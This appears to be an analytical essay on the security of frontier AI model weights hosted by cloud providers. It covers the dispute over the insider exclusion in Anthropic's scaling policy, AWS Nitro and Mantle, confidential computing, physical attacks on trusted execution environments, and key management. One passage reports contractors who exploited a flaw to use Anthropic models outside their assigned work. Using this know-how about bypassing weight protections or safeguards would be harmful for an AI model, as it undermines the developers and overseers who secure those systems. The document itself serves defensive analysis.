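His complaint was that a published commitment should mean something. He did not think the choice especially reckless, and he wasn't even sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

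The second step is weaker than it looks. A region on a price list is a place where customers can send requests, which may be forwarded elsewhere to reach the model. Models sold through Microsoft may also not be stored on Microsoft's machines, since many of the Claude models in Foundry come only with the Anthropic-hosted option. But the argument needs only one data centre at one host to hold the weights, and Amazon and Google certainly each had one that did. The third step includes what Habryka labelled a guess, that Anthropic had no cameras or tamper-proof entry logs of its own in its hosts' buildings.

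He also considered whether the three hosts might fall under the exception for about ten very capable non-state actors. He decided they didn't, because the theft he had in mind would need no state backing or zero-days, and because if Amazon and Google qualified, too many others would as well to keep the list near ten. This is probably his least convincing point. Anthropic worded the exception around what an actor is capable of, whatever method it uses, and Google employs people to find zero-days full time. Three hosts would also fit on a list of ten. The exception would have given Anthropic a decent defence, though its staff made a different one.

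### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments." He added that Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the clouds Habryka had named. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to, and agreed that this would settle the matter. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with these concerns.

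Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made that defence in more detail. He held that people with authorised access form a natural group whoever employs them. The same things make them hard to stop, and the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted, so extra security measures against them achieve less. He found that a definition published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, seemed to fit his reading. The danger that worried him at this level of capability was one or a few terrorists getting hold of the weights. He argued that security that keeps out most opportunistic thieves deals with that danger, and that a plot by a cloud company's executives would add little to it.

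The two replies are more consistent with each other than they first appear. If the same standard applies in every environment, so do its exclusions. Anthropic did not promise to stop its own engineers who have standing access to the weights, so it would be odd for it to have promised more about the equivalent engineers at Google. On this reading, an "insider" is an insider of whichever company runs the machine, which fits the demand that partners have their own insider-threat protections.

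But most readers did not see this. The footnote depends on the phrase "internal employees", which in an Anthropic document sounds like Anthropic's employees. Habryka said he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and none outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. He gave a 75% chance that a neutral judge would agree with him. Someone in the thread searched RAND's report on securing weights and found that its discussions of insider threats nearly always referred to employees, though one passage gave company employees only as an example.

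Habryka pointed out that the footnote covered access to *systems that process* weights, which would include anyone who could physically reach the machines. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the text used the wider wording. He said he counted partners' employees who had physical access to the machines, but no authorisation to see the weights, among the attackers Anthropic *did* promise to withstand. His impression was that Anthropic met that promise. He added that the decision was not his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

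That concession matters more than the argument over definitions. By the end, both men agreed that a data-centre manager acting without authority was in scope, but they disagreed on the factual question of whether such a person could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult, while Habryka guessed that with executive backing it would take only a mildly sophisticated team. Neither offered evidence about the machines, and the only people who have that evidence are obliged to keep it confidential.

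Nobody in the exchange dealt with executives very well. An executive who never touches a server has no persistent access, so on Karnofsky's reading they might be a *basic* insider, whom Anthropic promised to stop. They might also be a sophisticated insider, because they could request access, or the head of a corporate espionage team. Executives need their own row in the count because the same person could fall into any of these three categories under the policy.

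Another commenter noted that even honest employees create a risk, because criminals commonly get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access. If a large share of technical staff are out of scope as insiders, it's hard to see how a company can be highly protected against organised cybercrime, which is in scope. The same problem applies to every engineer at the cloud host who has a login.

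### Two thousand people, or fifty

The argument produced some numbers, and they are easy to misuse because they count different people.

Habryka estimated that the wide definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had asked would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky gave no total, but he thought that Anthropic's own people would outnumber outsiders under the definition and that the partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to weights. Habryka later put the number of people with both the opportunity and the motive to take the weights in the hundreds, then acknowledged that it might be only tens.

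In terms of the six-step count, the large figure covers everyone who could get near the machines, with or without permission. Karnofsky was talking about the first group and part of the second, so both estimates could be right. None of the figures came from a staff list; they are one person's guesses and another's impression.

Habryka also thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These too are one person's guesses, made in a comment thread. The year ended in November 2026, but the forecast still can't really be scored, because a theft that nobody noticed would leave no public record.

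Karnofsky doubted that teams of this kind exist at these companies, or that executives would approve of one unless AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued to Habryka on Twitter that the damage to Microsoft's value if somebody found out would far exceed any gain, and that the executives would go to prison.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Claude raises its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is under 10%. The expected gain is then 3% of the company's value, and the theft pays unless getting caught would cost more than about 30% of it. But this calculation is for shareholders, while the person who gives the order risks prison, and few people would accept that for a 3% rise in the share price. Habryka's counterexample was Volkswagen,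 whose staff committed outright fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. It shows that large companies sometimes do things that look irrational, but it's weak evidence for 6% or any other particular number.

The trust boundary includes any engineer at the host who could read the weights and any executive who could order it, whether or not anyone calls them insiders. The term "insider" only determines whether the developer has promised to protect the weights from that person, which is worth recording in a separate column.

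### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Habryka had suggested three fixes, in order of preference: explicitly exempting the big computing providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version.

The next version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 without the disputed passage. It has no list of attackers in and out of scope, no footnote on insiders and no clause on third-party environments. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that stealing weights won't make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threat in this recommendation is close to the one Karnofsky had described, and it does not include a cloud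 company's executive.

Anthropic addresses insiders again at a higher threshold, for AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. There it recommends protection against malicious "employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", and controls on employees and contractors up to and including the chief executive, but doesn't mention a host's staff. At the same threshold, it recommends that developers calibrate their security to the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says companies inside such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft ever joined one, a developer following this advice could stop treating its hosts as threats to its weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

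The old exclusion survives in a different document, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. There, Anthropic again puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for ASL-3, defines them by access as before, and still does not define "insider". A few lines away, it still names corporate espionage actors among those the security programme is meant to stop. The company was at least frank that it excluded sophisticated insiders because defending against them and capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

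The same report lists ten notable controls on the weights, which appear to apply to Anthropic's own staff. For example, a second employee approves a request for access, and only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing weights. The device rule can't describe Bedrock, because AWS operates it. The public evidence for the host's controls is still the 2025 requirement that they be equivalent.

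Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy don't mention insiders or hosts. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, keeps the section headings of 3.0, none of which is about hosts or third-party environments. Readers who need the current wording can look in the newest Risk Report, because Anthropic reissues these reports every three to six months. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the one published in August 2026 covers events up to 15 July.

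### What staff have actually done

The three documented cases below involve the kinds of people on the list, though none is a theft of weights from a host.

In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers passed instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who logged in and entered the commands. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the arrangement complied with government rules, and within days said it would stop using China-based teams for this work.

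ProPublica's story was about exposure, not stolen data or AI models. It shows that a support worker can have no access on paper and still decide what happens on a machine. A count of accounts would have included the escort who typed the commands but not the engineer who wrote them. Microsoft used this arrangement for one of the most demanding customers, so a developer renting machines should ask who writes the commands as well as who types them. It isn't publicly known whether a similar arrangement has ever been used on machines holding a frontier model.

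The second case is on the developer's side. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in 2026 to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic's monitoring did not catch it first, and the company learned of it in April from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. An API key only lets someone query the model, so these contractors don't count among the people who could reach the weights, but the case shows how easily a developer can leave its own suppliers off that list.

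The third case is the closest to the theft of a model. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets, and they later added charges of economic espionage. By their account, he spent about a year copying confidential material into the notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment, covering the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

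Ding was a legitimate employee of a company that hosts other developers' models, and nobody stopped him for a year. No executive ordered the theft, and the victim was his own employer. Habryka and Karnofsky hardly discussed engineers who steal alone for their own benefit, since most of their dispute was about orders from the top. The case is weaker evidence about weights, because Ding took documents that he could read as part of his work and easily send over an ordinary internet connection, while a frontier model runs to terabytes and very few people have any reason to open the files. But detailed knowledge of how the servers work would help somebody who wanted to attack the layers beneath a customer's model.

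## Checking what the hypervisor and the hardware shut out

If a host builds servers that its own staff can't log in to, far fewer people can reach the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell roughly this kind of protection. Amazon has published the most about how its version works and who has examined it, so AWS is the best example for learning how much such a claim covers. To protect weights, the claim also has to hold on the accelerators.

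### What Nitro takes out of reach

On a conventional server, the hypervisor runs on the same processors as the customers' virtual machines and handles their storage and network traffic. Administrators log in to it when something breaks, which gives them the same access to customers' memory that the hypervisor has.

AWS launched Nitro in 2017 to split these jobs up. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of a review for the British security consultancy NCC Group, describe it as the platform under every virtual machine that EC2, AWS's rental service, has started since early 2018. It has three parts:

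1. Nitro Cards are circuit boards that handle storage and network traffic and control the server as a whole. They work independently of the main board, its processors and its memory. The staff who look after storage and networking therefore have no need for software that runs next to the customer's program.
2. The Nitro Hypervisor does little more than divide up the processors and memory. It has no shell (a program for typing commands) and no SSH (the usual tool for remote login), according to Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a talk by an Amazon vice president. This removes the administrator's login.
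3. The Nitro Security Chip checks the server's firmware as it starts and blocks unauthorised changes. This stops someone from weakening the server before the hypervisor is even running.

Amazon's engineers still have to maintain the machines, which they do through administrative APIs, a fixed set of commands. Each command requires a token that identifies the engineer and expires quickly. AWS logs every request, including failed ones, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. No command lets an engineer read a customer's content, run arbitrary code, patch a single server or move a customer's data elsewhere. AWS also has no emergency procedure for switching the protections off. This is unusual, since many companies keep an all-powerful account for emergencies, and attackers look for it. Redford and Kuan concluded that an engineer who abused these commands could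 do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

If Nitro works as described, AWS's administrators are outside the trust boundary for a developer that rents machines from AWS and runs its own service on them.

AWS also always encrypts main memory on its newer processors, starting with Graviton2 (which Amazon designs), AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake. This helps protect data if someone removes a memory module from a server, but it doesn't cover the accelerators' own memory.

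### Mantle and the word "data"

Nitro protects a virtual machine from people outside it. That isn't enough in Bedrock, because AWS also runs the virtual machine and the program that loads the weights. Even if Nitro worked perfectly, it would not keep out an Amazon engineer with an ordinary login to the machine running Claude.

Mantle, the current inference engine for Bedrock, is Amazon's attempt to remove that login too. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* is the main account of it. Under Bedrock's ordinary rules, an operator gets the least access a task needs, only while the task lasts, and AWS logs and audits what they do. Under Mantle, no operator can sign in. AWS hasn't installed SSH, its own remote session tool or a serial console (a direct text connection to a machine) anywhere in the system. Staff administer it through automation and APIs.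 Every update to the inference software must be signed, and the system verifies the signature before installing the update.

AWS also uses attestation, through a component called NitroTPM, for the services that handle model weights and run the model on customers' prompts, so a machine with altered software should produce the wrong measurement.

According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, both Bedrock endpoints run on the same Mantle engine, and all Bedrock models get the zero-operator-access design. The name bedrock-mantle refers only to an address. By AWS's account, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most sensitive Claude models, therefore get the same protection as the others, even though they are only on the older endpoint.

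AWS defines zero operator access as its operators having no technical means to access *customer data*, and gives prompts and completions as examples. Its post mentions model weights only once, in a sentence about attestation, and doesn't promise there that no operator can read them.

The ban on logins probably also protects the weights on the serving machines, because it stops people from signing in and copying what is in memory, whoever owns it. But Anthropic has to deliver the weights to Amazon, and Amazon has to store them before a machine can load them. The promise about prompts doesn't cover either step, because neither involves prompts. Who can open the stored files, and who can edit the rules for decrypting them, depends on the keys.

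Wilson's June 2026 slides come closer to a claim about weights. He lists among the challenges of AI that inference must happen "without exposing inputs or model weights to operators", and on the same slide he describes inference as protected by Nitro. Wilson is a senior engineer who works on such systems, but this is a design goal on a slide, so I would not treat it as a specification. It also doesn't cover storage or delivery.

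Mantle's isolation also keeps the developer out. AWS says model providers can't reach customers' data because inference runs in an account that belongs to Bedrock. This protects customers, such as a bank that puts its documents in prompts, but it also prevents Anthropic from inspecting how AWS handles Anthropic's weights, so Anthropic depends on what AWS shows it. AWS doesn't say whether the developer receives the signed measurements or who else checks them. If only Amazon checks them, they protect Anthropic from a rogue Amazon engineer but not from Amazon itself.

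### Who signs the software

Since Amazon can release new versions of Nitro and Mantle, it matters how many people a release takes.

Redford and Kuan give a partial answer for Nitro. They found that its servers accept only tested and signed software from an authenticated deployment service, and that no employee can install code on them directly. A change must pass several separate checks before it reaches production. They concluded that a malicious person couldn't introduce an unauthorised function, even with an operator's access or as a member of the Nitro development team.

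AWS says that updates to Mantle must be signed, but not who holds the signing key, how many people review a change, or whether a model's developer sees the code that will handle its weights. A developer negotiating with AWS could reasonably ask about all three. Anthropic was a little more specific in June 2025, when it sketched a system in which the component that holds the weights accepts only programs signed by a secure build server. This is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic was describing research, not a finished service.

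None of this limits AWS as a whole, so Nitro's design does not protect against an executive who orders a theft. NCC Group's reviewers wrote that their findings give no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced into them.

### What NCC Group checked

When Amazon's engineers want to show that outsiders have tested Nitro, they point to the NCC Group review. AWS commissioned it in late 2022, and NCC published it in May 2023. The reviewers took seven claims from AWS and judged that the architecture fully supported each one:

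1. No employee has a way to log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative API can access a customer's content on it.
3. No employee has a way to access content on the server's own disks or on encrypted network volumes.
4. No employee has a way to access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs the use of those APIs.
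7. Servers run only tested and signed software from the authorised deployment service.

AWS quotes the verdict that, as a matter of design, NCC "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise [AWS] security claims". That verdict applies only to the design. The reviewers interviewed Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, watched demonstrations over shared screens and read internal documents that stayed on an AWS system. They ran no hands-on tests and did not examine the implementation of particular components in depth. They could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the real system matches its design.

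More surprisingly, the review's exclusions include the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and their software, and the physical security of the buildings. The review examined the commands that operators use and how Amazon builds and releases software, and assumed that the components underneath work as described.

NCC's design review is still useful evidence. Several weeks of discussion with the engineers would probably have exposed a forgotten back door in the design or an undocumented emergency login. But people have since overstated the review, which verified only the design of Nitro's restrictions on operators. Wilson writes in slides that NCC affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", and even Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a third party verified the restrictions themselves.

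NCC's third claim, from 2023, covers only *encrypted* network volumes, and the reviewers noted that customers can still choose unencrypted ones. Wilson's 2026 slide also omits this condition and rules out access to customer data on "remote EBS volumes" (Amazon's network disks) in general. AWS may have changed something since 2023. A developer that stores weights on such a volume should still encrypt it and not rely on the slide's broader claim.

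The reviewers also argued that Amazon's employees have no business reason to want customers' data and that getting access would go against the company's commercial aims. This argument works well for a hospital's patient records but less well for a frontier model's weights, since Amazon develops its own models and a rival's weights would be useful to it. The review also came out more than two years before AWS described Mantle, so it can't support any claim about Bedrock's current engine.

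### The machine-checked proof

In June 2026 Amazon released the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is much more rigorous but covers a smaller area. It is a small program beneath the hypervisor whose only job is to keep virtual machines apart. The hypervisor still controls which machines are created and where they are placed, but it can no longer access a customer's memory directly. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor must go through the engine for every operation that involves a customer's machine, and the engine checks each request first.

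This improves the weight boundary. A bug or malicious change in the large hypervisor should no longer be enough to expose the weights, because an attacker would also have to get past the small engine.

Amazon's engineers then wrote a precise description of how the engine should behave and proved that its code matches the description. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By the release, the total had reached 330,000 lines.

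Secrecy is the hardest property to state exactly. The engineers used an idea called noninterference. Let *s* ≈ *t* mean that an observer can't tell two states of the system apart. The engine keeps secrets if, for every step it takes,

*s* ≈ *t* implies step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*).

Suppose *s* and *t* are identical except for one number in a customer's private memory. The observer can't see that number, so the two states look the same. If some operation then set a public value to 1 whenever the private number was even, the observer could learn something about the number from the public value. The two states would be distinguishable, and the proof would fail. Amazon's version allows exceptions where a customer's machine deliberately releases information.

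Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the isolation properties hold across all possible behaviours of the system, but also that the verification covers the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, which limits the first claim. Chong, Dockins and colleagues write in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Accelerators normally attach to a server through PCI, the standard connection for add-on hardware, so the proof so far leaves out the part that a developer worried about weights would probably care about most.

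There are other limits:

- The engine comes only with Graviton5 processors. The first machines to have it are general-purpose ones, without the accelerators that a frontier model needs. Whether any server that holds Claude's weights has the engine is a gap.
- The proof assumes that the processor works correctly and that the Rust compiler, which turns the source code into a running program, makes no mistakes.
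- Amazon wrote the code, the description and the proof. It plans to let third parties inspect the source and the proofs, but Saidi gave no date.
- The proof is about a particular program. It can't stop Amazon from installing a different one.

InfoQ (2026) fairly described the result as mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines. The result gives strong reason to think that one AWS customer can't read another's memory on a Graviton5 machine, but weaker reason to think that Amazon can't read it.

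### Whether the protection reaches Amazon's accelerators

Wilson says that AWS enforces confidentiality "across hardware platforms and AI accelerators by design". He doesn't explain on the slides how AWS does this, and accelerators can be protected in very different ways.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect a model on an accelerator. In the first, the accelerator has built-in protections. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the chip and blocks debugging tools while it runs. In the second, the server reserves an ordinary accelerator for one protected virtual machine and treats it as an extension of that machine. The second method is easier because the chip needs no special features, but data travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not completely secure.

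Amazon's general claim sounds more like the second method, although it has announced plans for the first. In April 2024, Amazon and NVIDIA were developing a system that combined NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with Nitro, and Amazon promised that Trainium2, its own accelerator, would support the same "end-to-end encrypted flow" (Rama, 2024). It is unclear whether Trainium supports this flow today, or whether Bedrock uses it when serving Claude.

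### How confidential computing would move the host out

AWS divides confidential computing into two parts and says Nitro provides the first, protection from the cloud operator, without any work by the customer. Many engineers would object to calling this confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, defines the term as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Under that stricter definition, the processor protects the customer's memory even from the hypervisor, whereas Nitro relies on Amazon's hypervisor to keep everyone else out.

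A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer. The hardware stops even the operating system from reading its memory, turns off debugging tools inside it, and can produce a signed measurement of the program that is running there. For a model, the procedure in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them anywhere, including on the host's disks.
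2. A server starts the sealed environment, and the hardware measures each stage: the startup code, the operating system and the serving program.
3. The hardware signs the measurements, and an outside system checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects.
4. If they match, the environment receives the key, decrypts the weights and begins serving.
5. The weights go to the accelerator over an encrypted channel, or the accelerator decrypts them itself and the rest of the server only ever passes along scrambled data.

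The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the sealed area, including the server's other software, the network and the storage. If the system works, it makes no difference whether a host's administrator is honest. The hypervisor can switch the machine off but can't read the weights.

The chip maker stays inside the trust boundary because its hardware signs the measurement, and a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would defeat every protection that depends on it. Whoever builds the serving program also stays inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to address this with a reproducible build, in which the developer and the host each compile the same source code and check that they get identical files, so neither has to trust the other's copy. If the sealed environment can start in debug mode, an attacker can watch it work, so the developer should make sure that a machine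 in debug mode never gets the weights.

The paper also has an acknowledged gap, because it treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so their weights and intermediate results are spread over many. A design for a frontier model would have to protect the links between those chips too.

The table compares who could still obtain the weights on a machine running a cloud-run service.

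| Party | Conventional server | Nitro and Mantle, as AWS describes them | Confidential computing on processor and accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's administrator | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| One engineer on the hypervisor team | Inside, if nobody reviews the change | Outside, if reviews work | Outside |
| Host's management, by changing the hypervisor | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Whoever builds the serving program | Inside | Inside | Inside, unless others can check the build |
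| Chip maker | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Technician at the running machine | Inside | Gap; NCC did not examine it | Inside, if they can mount a physical attack |

Anthropic was not close to the last column when it described its plans in June 2025. Because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, it was exploring a loader, a small trusted program that would run in a separate virtual machine, decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerator. The hypervisor would isolate that machine, so the host would stay inside the trust boundary. Anthropic also urged hardware designers who hadn't built confidential computing into their accelerators to consider it. It called the work an early sketch. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since built the loader or runs it on any of the three clouds.

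### Google and Microsoft

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Google's Confidential VMs with Confidential Space and Microsoft's Confidential VMs as the counterparts to Nitro. They say these products provide *some* of the guarantees that a confidential service needs.

The evidence for Google's Confidential Space, a service for running sensitive programs in a sealed environment, is in one way better than the evidence for Nitro. NCC Group (2025) tested Confidential Space mainly by probing the live system, with some unreleased features switched on. The version it tested used Intel's TDX, which encrypts and isolates a whole virtual machine. That version could also send measurements to a verification service run by Intel, so that a company other than the host decides whether a machine is genuine. An earlier NCC Group review, in 2022, excluded side channels (leaks through things like timing) and attacks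 by someone with physical access to the processor.

But Confidential Space is a product that customers choose to use for their own programs, and it's unclear whether Google uses it to hold Claude's weights in the Google-managed service. The same goes for TPUs. Google's plan to add confidential computing later to its preview of OpenAI's models suggests that its managed model services don't have it automatically.

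There is even less evidence about Microsoft. It sells confidential virtual machines to customers, but it is unclear whether any of the seven Claude models on Azure, or OpenAI's models there, run on them. It is also unclear whether Microsoft has anything as strict as Nitro's ban on logins. The digital escorts of 2025 are weak evidence that it does not, at least for the government systems they worked on, because they logged in and typed commands. A developer should ask Microsoft for the equivalent of NCC's seven claims in writing, and for the name of whoever checked them.

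### Gemini in the customer's building

Google also lets customers run Gemini on servers in their own buildings, through Google Distributed Cloud. This reverses the usual arrangement, because Google is now the developer whose weights are at risk. The customer controls the machine and the building, and has unlimited time with both.

Google's offer relies on confidential computing. When NVIDIA announced its part in April 2025, it said the protections in its Blackwell chips would keep customers' prompts private and let the model's owner guard against unauthorised access. NCC's tests of Confidential Space are not evidence for or against this claim. Some of these installations have no connection to outside networks, so the system that checks the attestation presumably has to be on the customer's premises too. Google evidently considers the risk acceptable for the models and customers it has chosen.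 Whether this shows that weights are safe on someone else's hardware depends on which models Google releases this way and what else it requires, such as sealed cabinets or inspections.

### Attacks by someone at the machine

Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical attacks among the risks that a confidential system inherits from its hardware, but did not say how hard they would be. In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that such attacks could be cheap.

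TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, is the most important of these attacks for AI. The researchers attacked servers with current DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires opening the server and having administrator rights on it, which is difficult for an outsider, but a host already has the necessary access. The researchers recovered secret keys from environments protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, including keys that sign attestations. With one of those signing keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

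The researchers also used the stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential computing, and showed that a customer could receive a valid attestation while the work ran without any protection. They didn't break the encryption inside the graphics chip, but the result is nearly as bad for weights, because a developer that releases its weights to any machine with a valid attestation could release them to the attacker's machine.

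Two related attacks appeared a few weeks earlier. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM for about $50 and used it to defeat the memory protections of Intel's SGX, an older kind of sealed environment, and AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an attestation key from SGX. Both worked on older DDR4 memory, so a host with newer servers could have dismissed them until TEE.fail came out.

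Intel and AMD replied that their protections were never meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the memory, which is consistent with what they had promised. AMD said it had no plans to release a fix, so a developer can't wait for a software update to solve the problem.

TEE.fail provides little evidence for or against Amazon's claims about Nitro, because the researchers attacked features of Intel and AMD processors, and those claims depend mostly on Amazon's own cards and hypervisor. NCC left physical attackers out of its review, so there is no published test of what someone with physical access to a Nitro server could do.

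The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim is only to make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for the owner of a machine to get at the data inside. Having to open a server in a guarded building may well be enough to deter someone after a hospital's records. It is a much weaker deterrent when the data is a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and the attack equipment costs less than a laptop. RAND's report on weights had gone further, calling for the sealed environment itself to include protection against physical attacks at the report's two highest security levels. Until chips can provide that protection, a developer with weights on somebody else's servers depends on the data centre's locks, cameras and tamper alarms, and on the host to maintain them.

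## Tracing who controls the keys

Finding everyone who could get the key management service to decrypt the stored weights means following one set of weights from the developer to the host's accelerators. There are four questions to ask at each stage: who holds the key, who writes the rule for using it, who can change that rule, and who sees the log.

### From the developer's storage to the host's accelerators

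Weights run to terabytes, which is too much to send through a key service, so companies use envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the files, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays inside the key service, which unwraps data keys on request. Once a machine has the unencrypted data key, it can decrypt the files without contacting the key service again.

In a cloud-run service the weights pass through five stages:

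1. Encryption. The developer creates both keys, writes the rule and sees the log. The unencrypted originals still exist in the storage it used for training. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those originals once the encrypted copy is ready, or training inside a sealed environment.
2. Delivery. The developer gives the host's account permission to read the files and unwrap the data key, or hands over a copy that the host can already open. Two companies can now decrypt the weights.
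3. Storage. The host copies the files into its own storage. If it encrypts that copy again with its own key, the developer's rule no longer covers it.
4. Unlocking. A serving machine sends the wrapped data key to the key service, which checks the rule and returns the data key in a form the machine can read.
5. Loading. The machine decrypts the weights and puts them in accelerator memory.

People are most likely to overlook storage, because the developer may have encrypted the files perfectly and still not control the stored copy. If the developer runs its own service on rented machines, the files can stay in its own account until they are loaded. The host is then involved only as the owner of the machines and, usually, the key service.

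### Keys in the host's service

The simplest arrangement leaves every decision to the host. When ordinary AWS customers import their own models into Bedrock, AWS encrypts them by default with keys that AWS owns. Customers can't view or manage those keys or audit their use, so the answer to all four questions is AWS.

Customers can choose a key in their own account instead. According to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*, Bedrock then creates a grant, which gives it standing permission to use that key. The customer writes the key's policy and can revoke the grant or schedule the key for deletion. AWS documents both options for customers who bring their own model to Bedrock, but not for a company like Anthropic, whose model AWS sells to customers generally.

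When the developer sets the rules for a key, the host's staff can't quietly add themselves to the list of permitted users. The host as a company is still inside the weight boundary, though. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the provider "essentially has access" to a key service it runs, both physically and over the network, and could bypass the policy. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that clouds use to store keys, make it hard to extract a key, and Microsoft now builds its own into Azure's servers. But the host still controls the software that determines which requests a module answers.

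The developer's account is the other weak point, since a thief who takes over an administrator's login there can edit the policy. Using a separate key for each host and each model limits the damage and lets the developer cut off one host without disturbing the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that frontier weights contain more data than one key can safely encrypt.

Someone who steals the encrypted files without the key may still be able to use them later, if the key leaks or computers become able to break the encryption. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) treats the risk as current and sets a 2029 goal for moving critical products to encryption that should resist quantum computers. A ten-year-old model would have little commercial value, but if it could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it could still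 do so in 2036.

### Release only to an attested machine

A key policy normally names the accounts that may use a key. It can also require attestation, so that the key service unwraps the data key only for a machine running approved software. The machine includes a temporary public key in its signed measurement, and the key service encrypts the data key with that public key. The host's programs carry the reply to the machine but can't read it.

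Ordinary tenants can do this on all three clouds. AWS (2025) made it generally available for rented virtual machines in September 2025, including those with AI chips and GPUs. Before that, a customer could lock its own administrators out of a machine but could not verify that a particular machine was set up that way. Google Cloud can similarly release keys to programs in Confidential Space, and Azure can release them to confidential virtual machines through a feature it calls secure key release.

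A developer that runs its own service on AWS could therefore write a policy that lets only the approved serving program decrypt the weights, excluding even its own engineers. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI does this on any cloud.

The rule protects the weights only if the list of approved measurements stays current. If the developer replaces a flawed version of its serving program but leaves the old version's measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old program, exploit the flaw and receive the weights. On AWS, Amazon also designs the system that signs the measurement and runs the key service that checks it, so Amazon controls both sides of the exchange.

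RAND's two highest security levels call for a stricter design, in which the environment that runs the model also creates and stores the encryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this is awkward in practice because some sealed environments have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of a machine that must never be switched off.

### What AWS publishes about delivered models

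In 2024 a user of AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum, quoted Bedrock documentation of the time that described an "escrow account" for each model provider. The provider uploaded its models to this account, and Bedrock's inference account had permission to call them. The word "escrow" suggests that a neutral third party holds the weights for both sides.

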